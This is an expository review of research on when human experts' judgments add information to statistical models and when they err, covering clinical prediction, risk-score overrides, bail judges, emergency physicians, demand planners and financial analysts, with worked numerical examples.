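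Another response to a broken leg is to add it to the formula. Grove and Meehl accept that clinicians' successes may reveal data the formula ought to use, though they put this work in a "discovery phase" before anyone has to decide about the next patient. A clinician who keeps beating the formula for the same reason has found a missing variable. Adding that variable removes the reason to override the formula and leaves fewer exceptions.

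### When officials overrode risk scores

Criminal justice offers a more direct test, because many prison and probation services let staff change a formula's result and keep a record of both versions. An actuarial risk score adds up points for facts about an offender, such as age and previous convictions, and the total determines the person's risk category. Staff can override the score by moving the person to a different category. Researchers can later compare how well the original and changed categories predicted who reoffended.

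Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon published a meta-analysis in 2009 of 118 groups of sexual offenders, about 45,000 people in 16 countries. They measured accuracy as the difference in average score between people who reoffended and people who did not, in standard deviations. For predicting new sexual offences, the difference was 0.67 for actuarial scores designed for that purpose, 0.46 for a method in which assessors work through a fixed list of risk factors and then make their own overall judgment, and 0.42 for unstructured professional judgment. Only three of the studies covered overrides of actuarial scores, and in all three the adjusted scores were less accurate than the originals.

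In 2012, Stephen Wormith, Sarah Hogg and Lina Guzzo added a much larger set of cases, from Ontario, Canada, to the limited evidence from these three studies. They examined the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a checklist with 43 scored items that lets staff override the resulting risk level. Staff mainly used overrides to raise the level, particularly for sexual offenders, and the changed levels predicted reoffending less well than the originals. In 2018, Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent reported a similar loss of accuracy with the same checklist in Quebec.

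In a 2016 study of people under federal supervision in the United States, Thomas Cohen and colleagues also found that nearly all overrides raised the risk level. The people whose level was raised were rearrested at rates closer to those for their original level than to those for the new one. If officials had known things that the score missed, these people should have been rearrested at about the rate for the higher level.

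That makes the upward overrides look like a bias, and perhaps they were one. An official who lowers somebody's risk level may have to answer for a new crime, while few people will ever notice that an official raised a level unnecessarily. But an override is a decision about how to supervise someone, and it may not express a belief about probabilities at all. Officials could agree that a sexual offender has a low chance of reoffending and still want close supervision because another offence would do so much harm. Some services require an override for certain offences whatever the official thinks. Closer supervision may also prevent some crimes, which would make a correct override look mistaken afterwards. (Judges who depart from an algorithm's recommendation raise further difficulties of this kind.)

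An override also replaces the formula's category entirely, so it helps only when λ* is above 0.5. If an official's doubts justified only a quarter of the move, making the whole move would worsen the score. These studies are therefore good evidence against overrides as officials use them, but they can't show that the officials' doubts contained no information.

### What the critics had right

The psychologist Robert Holt, for decades the best-known critic of Meehl's conclusion, argued that many of the studies compared a well-developed formula with clinicians who had no chance to study the outcome they were supposed to predict. A therapist who understands patients well, for example, may have no experience predicting grades at a flying school. Grove and Meehl replied that experience and training made little or no difference in the 136 studies, and that clinicians who think they are exceptional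 should keep a record to prove it. They supposed, as an illustration, that perhaps one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, in which case any one clinician would need strong evidence to claim to be one of them.

That reply does not rule out people who do have the evidence. The studies mostly chose their judges by profession or availability, whereas superforecasters and Pro Forecasters were selected for accuracy. Satopää and colleagues found that the superforecasters they studied were far less noisy than untrained people. If formulas beat ordinary clinicians largely because formulas are consistent, they should have a smaller advantage over people selected for accuracy.

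In most studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, which weakens the complaint, also made by critics, that the studies restricted what clinicians could see. The 2000 meta-analysis found that clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview. But some extra notes in a file are not equivalent to months of contact with a patient, and few of the studies tested clinicians who had that much contact.

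The rule for including studies is a more important limit for AI forecasters. Grove and Meehl left out any study in which each side had information that the other lacked, and they found no study in which the formula had more data than the clinician. Both situations are now common. An AI forecaster may have read hundreds of news reports that the expert has not, while the expert has talked to people involved. The older studies compare a person with a formula when the person knows at least as much, so they don't cover disagreements between two forecasters who each know something the other doesn't.

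The outcomes may also have suited formulas. Fitting a formula requires many past cases with a recorded result, such as a grade, a relapse or a new arrest. When critics complained that most clinics have no formula, Grove and Meehl rightly replied that nobody can use what they don't have. But the 136 studies therefore come from areas where formulas are possible. They contain little about events with few precedents, where experts might do relatively better or both sides might do badly.

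A related objection was that a formula describes groups, while the clinician deals with a unique person. Grove and Meehl dismissed it, arguing that a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds would not accept the answer that statistics are irrelevant because every patient is different. In *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, Grove judged that the 1954 conclusion had stood up well.

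Grove and Meehl conceded that there is a real problem behind the objection. A person belongs to many groups, and the chance of relapse among people of the same age may differ from the chance among people with the same diagnosis. Statisticians call the group used for a prediction the reference class. A clinician and a formula may disagree because they use different reference classes, as when two forecasters start from different base rates for a cut in interest rates. The broken leg is an extreme case, since it moves the man from the class of regular cinema-goers to the class of people who can hardly walk.

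### When intuition deserves trust

Meanwhile, other psychologists were studying experts whose intuition worked. Gary Klein had interviewed fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds and often could not say how. Daniel Kahneman, who admired Meehl's work, had spent much of his career on the errors of intuitive judgment. The two worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed. In the resulting article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuition depends on the environment in which the expert learned it.

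Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain dependable signs of what will happen next, which they call high validity, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Firefighting and much of medicine meet the first condition fairly well. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands that they played correctly, but the better moves improve their chances reliably enough for skill to develop. Kahneman and Klein describe the future value of individual stocks and long-range political events as close to unpredictable, so nobody can develop real intuition about them.

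An expert's confidence does not show that these conditions are met, because people also feel sure of intuitions they formed in irregular environments. Formulas tend to be more accurate than experts when the signs predict the outcome only weakly, because they give each sign the same weight every time, while a person's weighting varies from case to case.

This partly explains why the two traditions had reached such different opinions of experts. A parole official learns years later, if at all, how a decision turned out, and hears mostly about the failures, while a fire commander sees within minutes whether the floor held. The same professional can also be skilled at one task and not at another. A psychiatrist gets quick feedback on how a patient reacts to a remark, but very little on whether the patient is well five years later.

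By these standards, human forecasters of public events fall somewhere in the middle, depending on the question. The US central bank has eight scheduled meetings a year, so an economist who has forecast its decisions for ten years has learned the results of about 80 forecasts, each within weeks of making it. A specialist on a particular civil war may have seen two ceasefires in the same period. If both disagree with an AI forecaster by 15 points, the economist's disagreement is more likely to reflect a learned skill. The specialist may still know of a broken leg, such as a commander's private promise to stop fighting, but would need to name it.

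## Can a disagreement show that the expert knows something the model does not?

If an expert can name a specific fact missing from the model, such as a broken leg, no statistical test is needed. But many experts can't name what they noticed, or noticed several small things at once. Given enough past cases, an analyst can still test whether these experts have useful information that the model lacks.

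The less accurate of two forecasters can still improve the other's forecast, so comparing overall accuracy doesn't show whether the expert knows something the model does not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model uses one recorded fact precisely, while an expert knows both that fact and an unrecorded one but judges each only as good or bad. The model can be much more accurate, but no model trained on the records could supply the expert's rough judgment of the unrecorded fact.

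### Swapping judgments between matching patients

Alur and colleagues tested emergency room physicians who decide whether to admit patients with acute bleeding from the stomach or bowel. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, combines nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and blood test results, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines let doctors send patients home if they score 0 or 1. Physicians can learn things the score leaves out, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

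The researchers had records of 3,617 patients from three hospitals. They treated each admission as a forecast that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome admitted | Share of other patients sent home |
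|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score made more correct decisions than the physicians at each of these thresholds. To find out whether the physicians nevertheless knew something extra, the researchers did the following:

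1. They paired patients who had the same values on all nine facts, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. They counted the physicians' wrong decisions among these patients.
3. For each pair, they tossed a (virtual) coin and, on heads, exchanged the two patients' admission decisions. Then they counted the wrong decisions again.
4. They repeated step 3 a thousand times and recorded how often the shuffled decisions did at least as well as the real ones, splitting ties at random.

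If the physicians relied only on the nine facts, plus whims unrelated to the outcome, swapping decisions between patients with the same nine facts would not tend to change the number of errors. The real decisions would then contain about as many errors as a typical shuffle. If they contain fewer than almost every shuffle, the physicians must have responded to something else that predicts the outcome.

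Swapping the two decisions in a pair changes the number of errors only if the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome. This was true of 70 of the 1,808 pairs. The physicians had admitted the right patient in 66 of them and the wrong one in 4. Physicians with no extra information would have split these pairs about evenly, so this is like getting 66 heads in 70 coin tosses. In 265 of the 1,808 pairs the patients were not quite identical, which might have helped the physicians a little. But the 1,000 closest pairs all matched exactly, and among them the physicians still admitted the right patient in 42 pairs and the wrong one in only 2.

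So the physicians knew something that the nine facts did not contain. The result doesn't show how useful that knowledge was, since it affected only 4% of the pairs, and a test like this can give overwhelming evidence of a small advantage. The test can also miss a real advantage when there are few cases. With only the 100 closest pairs, the count was 5 to 1, which luck would produce about 6% of the time by the test's way of counting ties.

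Alur and colleagues point out that a model's own prediction can be the only "fact" in the test, so the test can be used with an AI forecaster. An analyst would pair questions to which the AI gave the same probability, say 55%, and swap the expert's two forecasts, say 70% and 40%, within the pair. If such swaps usually worsen the expert's Brier score, the expert adds information to the AI's forecast. This checks for the same thing as an encompassing test but doesn't assume that a straight line fits the outcomes.

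But the expert might have passed the test by reasoning better from the same news. To isolate private information, the analyst would have to pair questions on which the AI had read equivalent material, and no two questions come with equivalent sets of several hundred news reports. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly when there are many recorded facts.

### Groups that a model cannot tell apart

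Identical cases are rare, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, work with groups of cases that a class of models can't tell apart. The class might be eight particular programs or every decision tree up to a certain size. A group is indistinguishable if, within it, no model's predictions covary with the outcomes by more than a small amount, α. The models may correctly identify the group as high-risk, but their predictions do little to show which of its members are at higher risk than the rest.

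Inside such a group, the models can do little better than give every case the group's average. An analyst can then fit a line that predicts the outcomes from the expert's judgments, which lowers the squared error by

Cov(expert, outcome)² / Var(expert).

Judgments between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so the improvement is at least 4 × Cov(expert, outcome)². The fitted line provably beats every model in the class by at least this much, less an allowance of 2α. Where the expert's judgments don't covary with the outcomes, the line is flat and the expert's judgments don't change the prediction.

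One study tested this question on 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists and eight algorithms from a public competition judged each image for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Over all 500 images, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. In one group of 148 patients (29.6%), however, all eight algorithms judged that every patient had the condition.

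The published rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The three radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and 8 of the 42, whereas the algorithms cleared none. The radiologists were clearly better on the measure the researchers used, a correlation that is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. But they also cleared some patients who were ill. In total, the radiologists got 107, 97 and 107 patients right, and the algorithms got 106. Replacing the algorithms with a radiologist in this group would therefore have added at most one correct answer.

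The radiologists' answers are more useful as evidence. The first radiologist cleared 35 of the 148 patients. Of those 35, 17 (49%) had the condition, compared with 89 (79%) of the other 113. Forecasting 49% for the cleared patients and 79% for the rest, instead of 72% for everyone, lowers the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.187. The percentages were calculated from the same patients used to measure the score, so the gain on new patients would probably be smaller.

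The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did, so they had no private information in the ordinary sense. They read the same picture differently. The correct answers also came from other radiologists, so a habit that radiologists share would count as expertise.

In another dataset, people looked at photographs of teams who had attempted an escape room and guessed whether each team had got out. A model that used 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72% of the time, while the best group of people was right 67% of the time. The researchers built the model so that no small decision tree could improve much on its forecasts. The model's forecasts divided the photos into three groups, and people's guesses still predicted success within each one. Here the people had information that the model lacked, because they saw the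 whole photo.

An expert can also know something the model does not without it changing any decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, combined an X-ray model with the readings of five radiologists for five conditions, and varied how bad a needless treatment was relative to a missed case. When the two were equally bad, a doctor should act above a 50% chance of disease, and the radiologist tended to improve decisions most in the cases where they improved predictions most. When needless treatment was five times as bad, a doctor should act only above 83%, and in 97% of the sharpest disagreements the radiologist's reading was not enough to change the decision. Similarly, a company that will fix the rate on its loan only if the chance of a rate cut falls below 30% will make the same decision whether the chance is 55% or 70%.

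### Which judges gain by overriding an algorithm

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant, mainly on age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

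A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done (the selective labels problem), but they could estimate it because cases reached judges more or less at random and some judges released nearly everyone.

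On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Judges could do worse than random because they tended to jail people who were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants, including those jailed.

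The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The standard error on that share is 6 points, so the true share may be nearer to zero or to 20%, and it fell to 5% against a more sophisticated algorithm. There is good evidence that the differences between judges were not just luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into earlier and later halves. When the earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse relative to the algorithm, the rate in the later cases was 0.69 points worse on average.

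Years of experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges were in the better group, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. The better judges did not override the algorithm less often. Both groups used the facts the algorithm uses in nearly the same way, so the researchers looked at whether the better judges had private information.

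Researchers trained one program to predict the release decisions of the better judges and another to predict those of the weaker judges, using only the facts the algorithm had. If judges make better decisions than the program that imitates them, they must be getting something useful from other facts. The better judges did outperform their program, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. But this was more or less bound to happen, because the researchers had sorted the judges by performance and the two programs performed about equally well. The persistence of the judges' records is stronger evidence that the better judges knew something the algorithm did not.

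Most of what the judges knew was available to others. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that included the defendant's address, a description of the charges and an official's notes about matters such as mental illness. The algorithm did not use this material, but an AI forecaster could read the report. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race.

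An override can also reflect a judge's circumstances. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Presumably the judges' knowledge of the defendants had not changed in those weeks, only the electoral risk of being seen to release the wrong person.

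### The size and direction of an adjustment

Companies that sell thousands of products usually use software to forecast each product's sales from its past sales, then have planners change some of the forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. At three of the companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, small ones often reduced accuracy, and downward changes were much more likely to help than upward ones.

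An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the details for the three manufacturers, which made drugs, food and cleaning products. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and a change is "small" if it is below the median size for changes in the same direction.

| | Upward changes | Downward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
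| Large changes in the right direction | 74% | 79% |
| Median error, software → planners | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Average error, software → planners | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |

Planners who raise a forecast by a small amount get the direction right only slightly more often than chance. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that large changes take some courage, so planners make them only when they have a good reason, such as news of a promotion. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early, before they get tired.

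The upward changes show that an expert can be right about the direction of a correction but wrong about its size. They typically took the software's forecasts from about 10% too low to about 9% too high. The planners had noticed something real but corrected for it by roughly twice as much as needed, so applying about half of each change (a λ of about 0.5) would have worked better in the typical case. Their downward changes were more accurate, taking forecasts from 14% too high to 2% too low. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that all the changes together cut the average error at these companies by 3.6 percentage points, and that banning upward changes would have increased the reduction to more than 20 points.

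Results looked much worse at the fourth company, a retailer, where the average error rose from 32% to 65% when planners raised a forecast. This was because the planners were often estimating how much stock would be enough to avoid running out, which is higher than the most likely level of sales. They had never defined what their forecasts were meant to predict. Fildes and Goodwin learned this by studying how the planners worked. Comparing forecasts with outcomes couldn't have distinguished the problem from bad judgment.

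The idea that large changes reflect reliable information is an inference from their size, and later work suggests it is optimistic. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. Planners' changes improved forecasts for only just over half of the products, though large downward changes usually helped. The paper found weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

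### Soft information, bias and noise in analysts' forecasts

Researchers can compare stock analysts' earnings forecasts with statistical forecasts that use only public data. De Silva and Thesmar (2024), in *Noise in Expectations*, found that the analysts are more accurate over short horizons and less accurate over long ones. They divided the difference in accuracy into the analysts' information advantage, their bias and their noise. As the horizon lengthens, the information advantage shrinks quickly, while bias and noise increase strongly.

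*The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms* (Ye 2025), a preliminary draft, applies the same approach to 47 countries and more than 200 economic shocks. The approach uses two machine forecasts, one of a company's earnings and one of what analysts will say about them. Suppose that, given the public data, the earnings forecast is $2.00 a share and the forecast of what analysts will say is $2.10, and that a particular analyst then says $2.25. The 10 cents between the two machine forecasts are bias, because anyone with the public data could have predicted that analysts' forecasts would be too high. The other 15 cents mix noise with soft information, which is knowledge that is not in the public data, such as an impression from talking to managers. A single forecast isn't enough to separate the two, but over many forecasts only the soft information correlates with actual earnings.

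Ye finds that soft information gives analysts a substantial advantage over the machine in near-term forecasts at the start of a shock, but that the advantage shrinks as bias and noise grow. Early in the 2020 pandemic, analysts expected a quick end to the crisis and beat the algorithms. Later their forecasts became too pessimistic, and the machine overtook them. Soft information contributed more in emerging markets, where companies publish less, but bias and noise also grew faster there. An analyst's departure from the machine in the first weeks of a crisis therefore deserves more attention than an equally large one six months later.

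### What the expert knows, and for how long

None of the statistical tests identifies the private information. The physicians may have gotten their 66 pairs right by asking about blood thinners, noticing that a patient looked pale, or listening to a worried relative. An analyst who suspects a particular fact mattered can add it to the model and rerun the test, provided somebody recorded it. If the physicians' advantage shrinks, the fact was probably part of what they knew.

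A positive result also can't show whether the expert's advantage will last, because it is estimated from past errors. The bail judges' skill did persist, but under a single version of the algorithm and for less than four years. The analysts' advantage could disappear within one crisis.

### Asking only for the missing part

If an expert is useful mainly for their private information, it may be a mistake to ask them for a full forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking instead for a "private information adjustment", which is how much the algorithm's forecast should change because of information the expert has and the algorithm doesn't use. The paper proves in simplified models that this gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors.

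Suppose a planner knows about promotions, which typically move a product's sales by 30 units in either direction, and the algorithm predicts everything else perfectly. (The unit figures are made-up standard deviations.) If the planner forecasts total sales, they make a random error of 40 units in judging ordinary demand and another of 20 in judging the promotion, which combine to about 45. If they estimate only the promotion's effect, as an adjustment to the algorithm's forecast, their error is 20. To minimize the final error, an analyst would move the algorithm's forecast 31% of the way toward the planner's full forecast, or add 69% of the adjustment. The error falls from 30 units to 25 with the full forecast and to 17 with the adjustment. A planner who made no random error about ordinary demand would do equally well either way.

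In the interest-rate example, an analyst would ask the economist how far this morning's conversation with people at the bank should move the AI's 55% forecast. If the economist says ten points higher, the forecast becomes 65%. The economist's own forecast of 70% combines what they heard at the bank with their reading of inflation figures that the AI also had.

This works only if the economist knows roughly what information the AI has already used. That was easy with nine recorded facts, but a system that searches the web may have found a news report of the same conversation, and the adjustment would then count that conversation twice. The economist would need to see the AI's list of sources before answering.

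The demand planners also show that asking for adjustments does not by itself produce good ones, since adjusting the software's forecast was already their job. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) got more accurate forecasts when an algorithm learned how to weight planners' judgment against the model than when planners adjusted the model's forecast themselves. Fildes and Goodwin advise planners not to change a forecast without recording an explicit reason, so an expert who has none can answer "no adjustment".

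## Can a disagreement expose human bias or error?

Disagreement with a model can also expose an expert's errors. If an expert has the same facts as a model but keeps disagreeing with it in the same direction, and the model is repeatedly closer to the truth, the expert is misreading something. This kind of comparison revealed the demand planners' habit of raising forecasts too far, because actual sales were eventually known. Judges and doctors are harder to check because their decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

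### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether that person would have come to court. The recorded outcomes cover only the defendants the judge chose to release, so they don't represent all defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, named this difficulty.

Suppose 200 defendants have identical files, but half have a relative who will bring them to court. The judge learns this at the hearing, and nobody records it. If released, 10 of the 100 with such a relative would miss their court date, as would 50 of the 100 without one. The judge releases everyone with such a relative and jails everyone else. The records then show 100 releases and 10 missed dates, so a model trained on them gives every defendant with this file a 10% risk. The 100 jailed defendants were five times as likely to miss court as those released, but the model rates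 both groups the same, which makes the judge's decision to jail them look like an error.

Comparing the strict judge with a more lenient one can reveal the mistake. If the court assigns cases at random, the lenient judge's 200 defendants will have about the same mix as the strict judge's. Say the lenient judge releases 180 of them, everyone with a relative and 80 of the others, and 50 of the 180 miss court. The other 20 outcomes are unknown, so between 50 and 70 of the 200 would miss court if all were released. The strict judge's group should have roughly the same total, but only 10 of the defendants that judge released missed court. So about 40 to 60 of the 100 people in jail would have missed court, far more than the 10% the model predicted.

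The strict judge might instead have relied on an impression unrelated to risk, such as a defendant's posture. The released and jailed defendants would then be equally risky, and the same comparison would give a different answer.

| | The judges notice a real difference | The judges' impressions mean nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge's released defendants who miss court | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
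| Lenient judge's released defendants who miss court | 50 of 180 | 54 of 180 |
| Possible total for all 200 defendants | 50 to 70 | 54 to 74 |
| Strict judge's jailed defendants who would have missed court | 40 to 60 of 100 | 24 to 44 of 100 |

The method depends on random assignment, and it is most precise when some judges release nearly everyone. Without such judges, an analyst has to fill in the missing outcomes another way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes relying on the human decision in cases where experts nearly always agree. That is sensible if the experts agree because they are right, but it would hide any mistake they all make.

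### What New York's judges missed

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 550,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. When deciding on pretrial release, judges were required by New York law to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's age, criminal record and current charge.

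Mistaken releases are easy to see because everyone the judges released had a chance to miss court. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the top 1% of predicted risk. Of those they released, police rearrested 63%, and 56% missed a court date, compared with about 15% of all released defendants. The judges may have picked the safer half of this group, but that half was still very risky.

To look for mistaken detentions, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. In an invented example, lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 180 miss court, and strict judges release 800 of a similar 1,000, of whom 150 miss court. The researchers take the 900 defendants the lenient judges released and let the algorithm jail the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 60 of those 100 missed court, the remaining 800 include 120 who did. The algorithm has then matched the strict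 judges' release rate with 30 fewer missed court dates, and the calculation uses only the outcomes of defendants who were actually released. The method can only test making lenient judges stricter, because it can't show what would have happened to the defendants they jailed.

In the real data, the algorithm chose additional people to jail much better than the strict judges did. The strict judges jailed additional people from every level of predicted risk, not just the riskiest of the remaining defendants.

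The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm made all the decisions. Crime, which in the paper mainly means missing court, fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The simulation relied on an assumption about how the defendants jailed by judges would have behaved if released, starting from the behaviour of released defendants with similar files. The example of the relatives shows how that can go wrong. The comparison between lenient and strict judges is better evidence that judges made mistakes, while the simulation gives a rougher idea of how much harm the mistakes did.

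Some of the judges' error was noise. A program that the researchers trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of the variation in a judge's decisions had nothing to do with risk. Judges also tended to jail low-risk people who faced a serious charge and release high-risk people who faced a minor one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on these results in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019) and called this pattern "current offense bias". The charge is the most prominent fact at a bail hearing, and judges gave it more weight than it deserved.

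### Who gets a test for heart attack

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer applied similar reasoning to emergency physicians in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). Doctors can give a patient who may be having a heart attack a stress test or a catheterization, in which they thread a tube into the arteries of the heart. Both tests are expensive and carry some risk, and they are useful mainly if they find a blockage that doctors can treat, for instance with a stent that holds the artery open.

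The researchers trained a model to predict from a patient's records whether a test would lead to such a treatment. The outcome is known only for patients doctors considered risky enough to test, whereas the bail study had outcomes only for defendants judges considered safe enough to release. Unnecessary tests are therefore easy to see, but missed heart attacks are not.

Physicians tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, and these tests rarely led to treatment. Testing cost more than $1 million per year of life gained among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with less than $50,000 among the fifth with the highest. If a year of life is worth $150,000, more than half of the tests were not worth their cost.

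Physicians also left many high-risk patients untested. Because these patients had no test results, the researchers looked at their outcomes over the next 30 days. Heart attacks, other serious cardiac events and deaths were common enough among them that clinical guidelines would have called for a test. The researchers excluded patients for whom aggressive treatment might make no sense, such as the very old and the terminally ill. If physicians had skipped the tests because they knew the untested patients were safe, those patients should have done better than the model predicted.

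A patient who has a heart attack after going home was clearly at risk, but that doesn't prove that a test would have helped. The researchers therefore compared emergency room shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. Patients don't choose which shift they arrive on, so this comparison works like the one between lenient and strict judges. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts that tested more were less likely to die over the following year. Low-risk patients gained nothing from the extra testing.

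The study also examined why the physicians made these errors. Their decisions fitted an overly simple model of risk that left out relevant facts. They also gave too much weight to symptoms that stand out or fit the usual picture of a heart attack, above all chest pain. Physicians were more likely to test patients with chest pain than the risk justified, and less likely to test patients whose risk came from a less obvious combination of facts. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this psychological evidence suggestive, and it is weaker than the evidence that the errors occurred.

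This is consistent with the study of bleeding patients, in which emergency physicians knew something that was not among the nine facts the formula used. The same doctor can notice a useful sign that nobody recorded and still give too much weight to chest pain.

### When the human has a different aim

The main objection to all such studies is that the human may not be trying to predict the same thing as the model. Suppose one defendant has a 40% chance of missing court and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime, while a second has a 15% chance of missing court and a 10% chance of committing a violent crime. A judge who releases the first and jails the second will look mistaken when compared with a model that predicts missed court dates. But if the judge regards a violent crime as ten times as bad as a missed date, the expected harm is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for the first defendant and 0.15 + 1.0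 = 1.15 for the second, so the disagreement comes from a different goal and not from a prediction error.

Kleinberg and colleagues answered the objection by checking whether their algorithm made other things worse. In their simulations, crime fell in every category, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. These checks cover the aims they could measure, but a judge may also care that a defendant would lose a job or has small children at home, and the records contain little information about either.

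The same physicians gave heart tests to low-risk patients and passed over high-risk ones. Fear of lawsuits or income from each test would lead to too many tests, and pressure to save money would lead to too few, but neither explains why physicians made both errors.

Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) works out in general what an analyst has to assume before calling a decision a prediction mistake. There are two conditions:

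- The analyst must know of some fact that affects the risk but that the decision-maker does not care about for its own sake.
- There must be limits on the missing outcomes, such as those that lenient judges provide.

Suppose a judge releases any defendant whose risk seems to be below a cutoff. The analyst doesn't know the cutoff, and it may depend on how serious the charge is, so the analyst compares only defendants with the same charge. Of the young defendants the judge released, 45% missed court. Of the older defendants the judge jailed, at most 30% would have missed court, judging by the lenient judges' cases. If the judge's risk estimates are accurate on average, the cutoff must be at least 45%, because the judge released a group with that risk, and at most 30%, because the judge jailed a group with no more risk than that. No cutoff can satisfy both conditions, so the estimates must be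 wrong.

The contradiction holds whatever private information the judge had, since that information would only help the judge put people on the right side of the cutoff. But it does not hold if the judge cares about age itself. A judge who especially wants to keep young people out of jail may use a cutoff of 50% for them and 25% for everyone else, in which case both decisions make sense. If an analyst allows the judge's aims to depend on every recorded fact, some set of aims would justify any pattern of decisions, so the analyst can never show a mistake.

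Rambachan applied the test to New York's bail judges and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes, even allowing their aims to vary with characteristics such as the defendant's race and age. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, where judges responded too little to the difference in risk between the two groups. Angelova and colleagues found that a much larger share of judges, 90%, did worse than an algorithm. The two studies cover different cities and use different standards. Judges commonly do worse than an algorithm on one measure, but it is much harder to fail a test that allows for differences in their aims and for private information. A judge who passes may still be making mistakes that can't be detected from the data.

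### Finding an error that nobody had thought of

In these studies the analysts already had the facts that the decision-makers misused. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) started from a gap between what a model could predict about judges and what existing theories could explain. They used bail decisions and defendants' mug shots from a county in North Carolina.

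A model that saw nothing but the photograph predicted the judges' decisions surprisingly well. It accounted for up to half of the variation that was predictable at all. Race, other demographic facts and the features that psychologists already knew to affect judgments of faces did not explain most of this. The judges were responding to something in the face, or to something that goes with it, for which nobody had a name. The researchers looked for it in four steps:

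1. They used an image generator to make artificial faces and altered each one until the model's predicted chance of jail changed a good deal.
2. They showed people pairs of faces, one with a high predicted chance and one with a low one, and asked what the difference was.
3. They collected the most common answers and asked other people to rate the real photographs for that feature.
4. They tested whether the ratings predicted what the judges had decided.

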